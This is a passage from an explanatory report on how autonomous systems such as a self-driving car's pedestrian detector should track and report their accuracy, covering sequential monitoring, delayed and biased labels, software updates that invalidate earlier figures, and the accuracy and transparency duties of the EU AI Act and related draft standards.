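The simple version reacts slowly if accuracy falls after a long good period, because hundreds of successes will have pushed the score far below 1. Engineers can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The reset makes false alarms certain given enough time, so engineers also need to set a higher limit. A limit of 1,000 allows no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 cases on average, and detects a fall to 88% in a little over 100 cases.

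All of this requires someone to label each case as a success or a failure, and labels often arrive late. If a fleet has 50 relevant encounters a week and labelling takes six weeks, the score is always 300 cases behind. At the costs in the handover example, wrongly continuing in those 300 cases costs 300 × (12 − 5) = 2,100 more than handing over.

The labeled encounters may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the system would fail in 120 of 1,000 encounters, for a true accuracy of 88%, but drivers take over in 100 that look dangerous, including 70 of the failures. If engineers count only the 900 encounters that the system finished, they find 50 failures and calculate an accuracy of 94.4%. The sequential test would then flag the condition only about one time in five. Reviewing only crashes and complaints causes the opposite error, because three reviewed failures in a row raise the score to 27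 even if the system succeeded thousands of times between them.

The remedy is to label a random sample of all encounters, including those in which the driver took over. A recording of a takeover may still show whether the detector had marked the pedestrian in time.

A report can also go out of date during a single task. Conlon and colleagues warn that a self-assessment given in advance "can quickly become stale" in longer or more complex work. Their later paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), considers having the robot reassess itself when certain events occur during the task, so that people can adjust how much it does on its own. A car could similarly update its report when rain begins or the street lamps end.

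### Why a software update voids a claim

The test record for version 4.2 no longer describes the detector in use once the manufacturer installs version 4.3. The new version may be more accurate overall but less accurate in one condition. If an update raises accuracy from 98% to 99% by day but lowers it from 88% to 82% at night, and 90% of cases occur by day, overall accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.3%. The manufacturer could truthfully announce an improvement even though the failure rate at night rose by half, from 12% to 18%.

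An update can also make the self-assessment wrong without changing the system's accuracy. If version 4.3 produces higher confidence scores than version 4.2, a correction fitted to the old scores will give the wrong probabilities. A change to the condition detector can make the car report the rate for the wrong condition.

Engineers can retest a new version by running it and the old one on the same existing recordings and looking at the cases where the results differ. Suppose that in 400 night recordings, version 4.3 fails in 12 cases that version 4.2 got right and succeeds in 5 that version 4.2 got wrong. If the versions were equally good, at least 12 of the 17 differences would favor the old one about 7% of the time. This is a reason to collect more recordings, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

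Recordings work well for testing whether a detector marks a pedestrian, but not for testing braking or steering, where the car's actions change what happens next. If engineers also used the recordings to develop version 4.3, they need new ones to test it.

Until the retest is complete, the report should read "Version 4.3 not yet tested at night; version 4.2 succeeded in 88% of cases". The old rate is still a useful starting point, as long as the driver can see which version it describes.

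### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this reporting compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their systems' level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

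Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider has tested and users can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. The instructions must describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the time of the initial assessment, and any maintenance the system needs, including software updates. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, urges providers to avoid misunderstandings and misleading statements.

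The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

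DARPA's rider would not benefit directly from the AI Act's requirements. EU vehicle-approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, which covers products whose own laws will eventually include matching requirements. The instructions required under the AI Act are also meant for deployers, the people or organisations that use a system professionally, so a passenger might never see them. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to Section B. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

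Articles 13 and 15 require a provider to name circumstances that affect accuracy, but they do not explicitly require a separate success rate for each one. The statement "95.2% accurate; rain and darkness may reduce accuracy" would seem to include both an accuracy figure and the circumstances that affect it, even if accuracy on wet nights were 70%. A regulator could still object that it is misleading or incomplete. The articles also don't specify how to define rain or darkness, how many trials each condition needs, or whether to give an uncertainty interval.

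Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, which matches the first step of an audit. But the provider chooses the thresholds, as long as they are appropriate to the system's purpose. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a policy paper on Articles 13 and 15, identifies as a central difficulty that the Act covers so many kinds of technology and use. A single required accuracy would make little sense for both a medical scanner and a program that sorts job applications, but a required format for reporting accuracy by condition would be easier to apply to both.

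The Act requires systems to keep automatic logs and providers to evaluate risks using data gathered after release. Providers must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have reason to think breaks the rules. The articles on accuracy set no expiry date for a declared figure, but the instructions must be correct. A provider that left an old figure in them after an update had made the system less accurate would probably be in breach.

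### The European standard on accuracy

Standards could fill in the missing details. A company that follows a harmonised standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy among the subjects on which the Commission asked for standards. In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

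The numbering of the accuracy standard has since changed. Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists EN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness whose comment period closed in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg, listed the same number as a draft on transparency and included no part on accuracy.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a separate "Part 4: Accuracy" began on 4 August 2026, leaving less than five months to meet the target. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the part will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it is unlikely to define conditions as specific as rain on an unlit road.

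Another draft standard is more relevant to driving and robotics. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18281, which covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems and was published for public comment in April 2026. A vision standard could require separate results for darkness, rain and fog, with the number of test cases for each.
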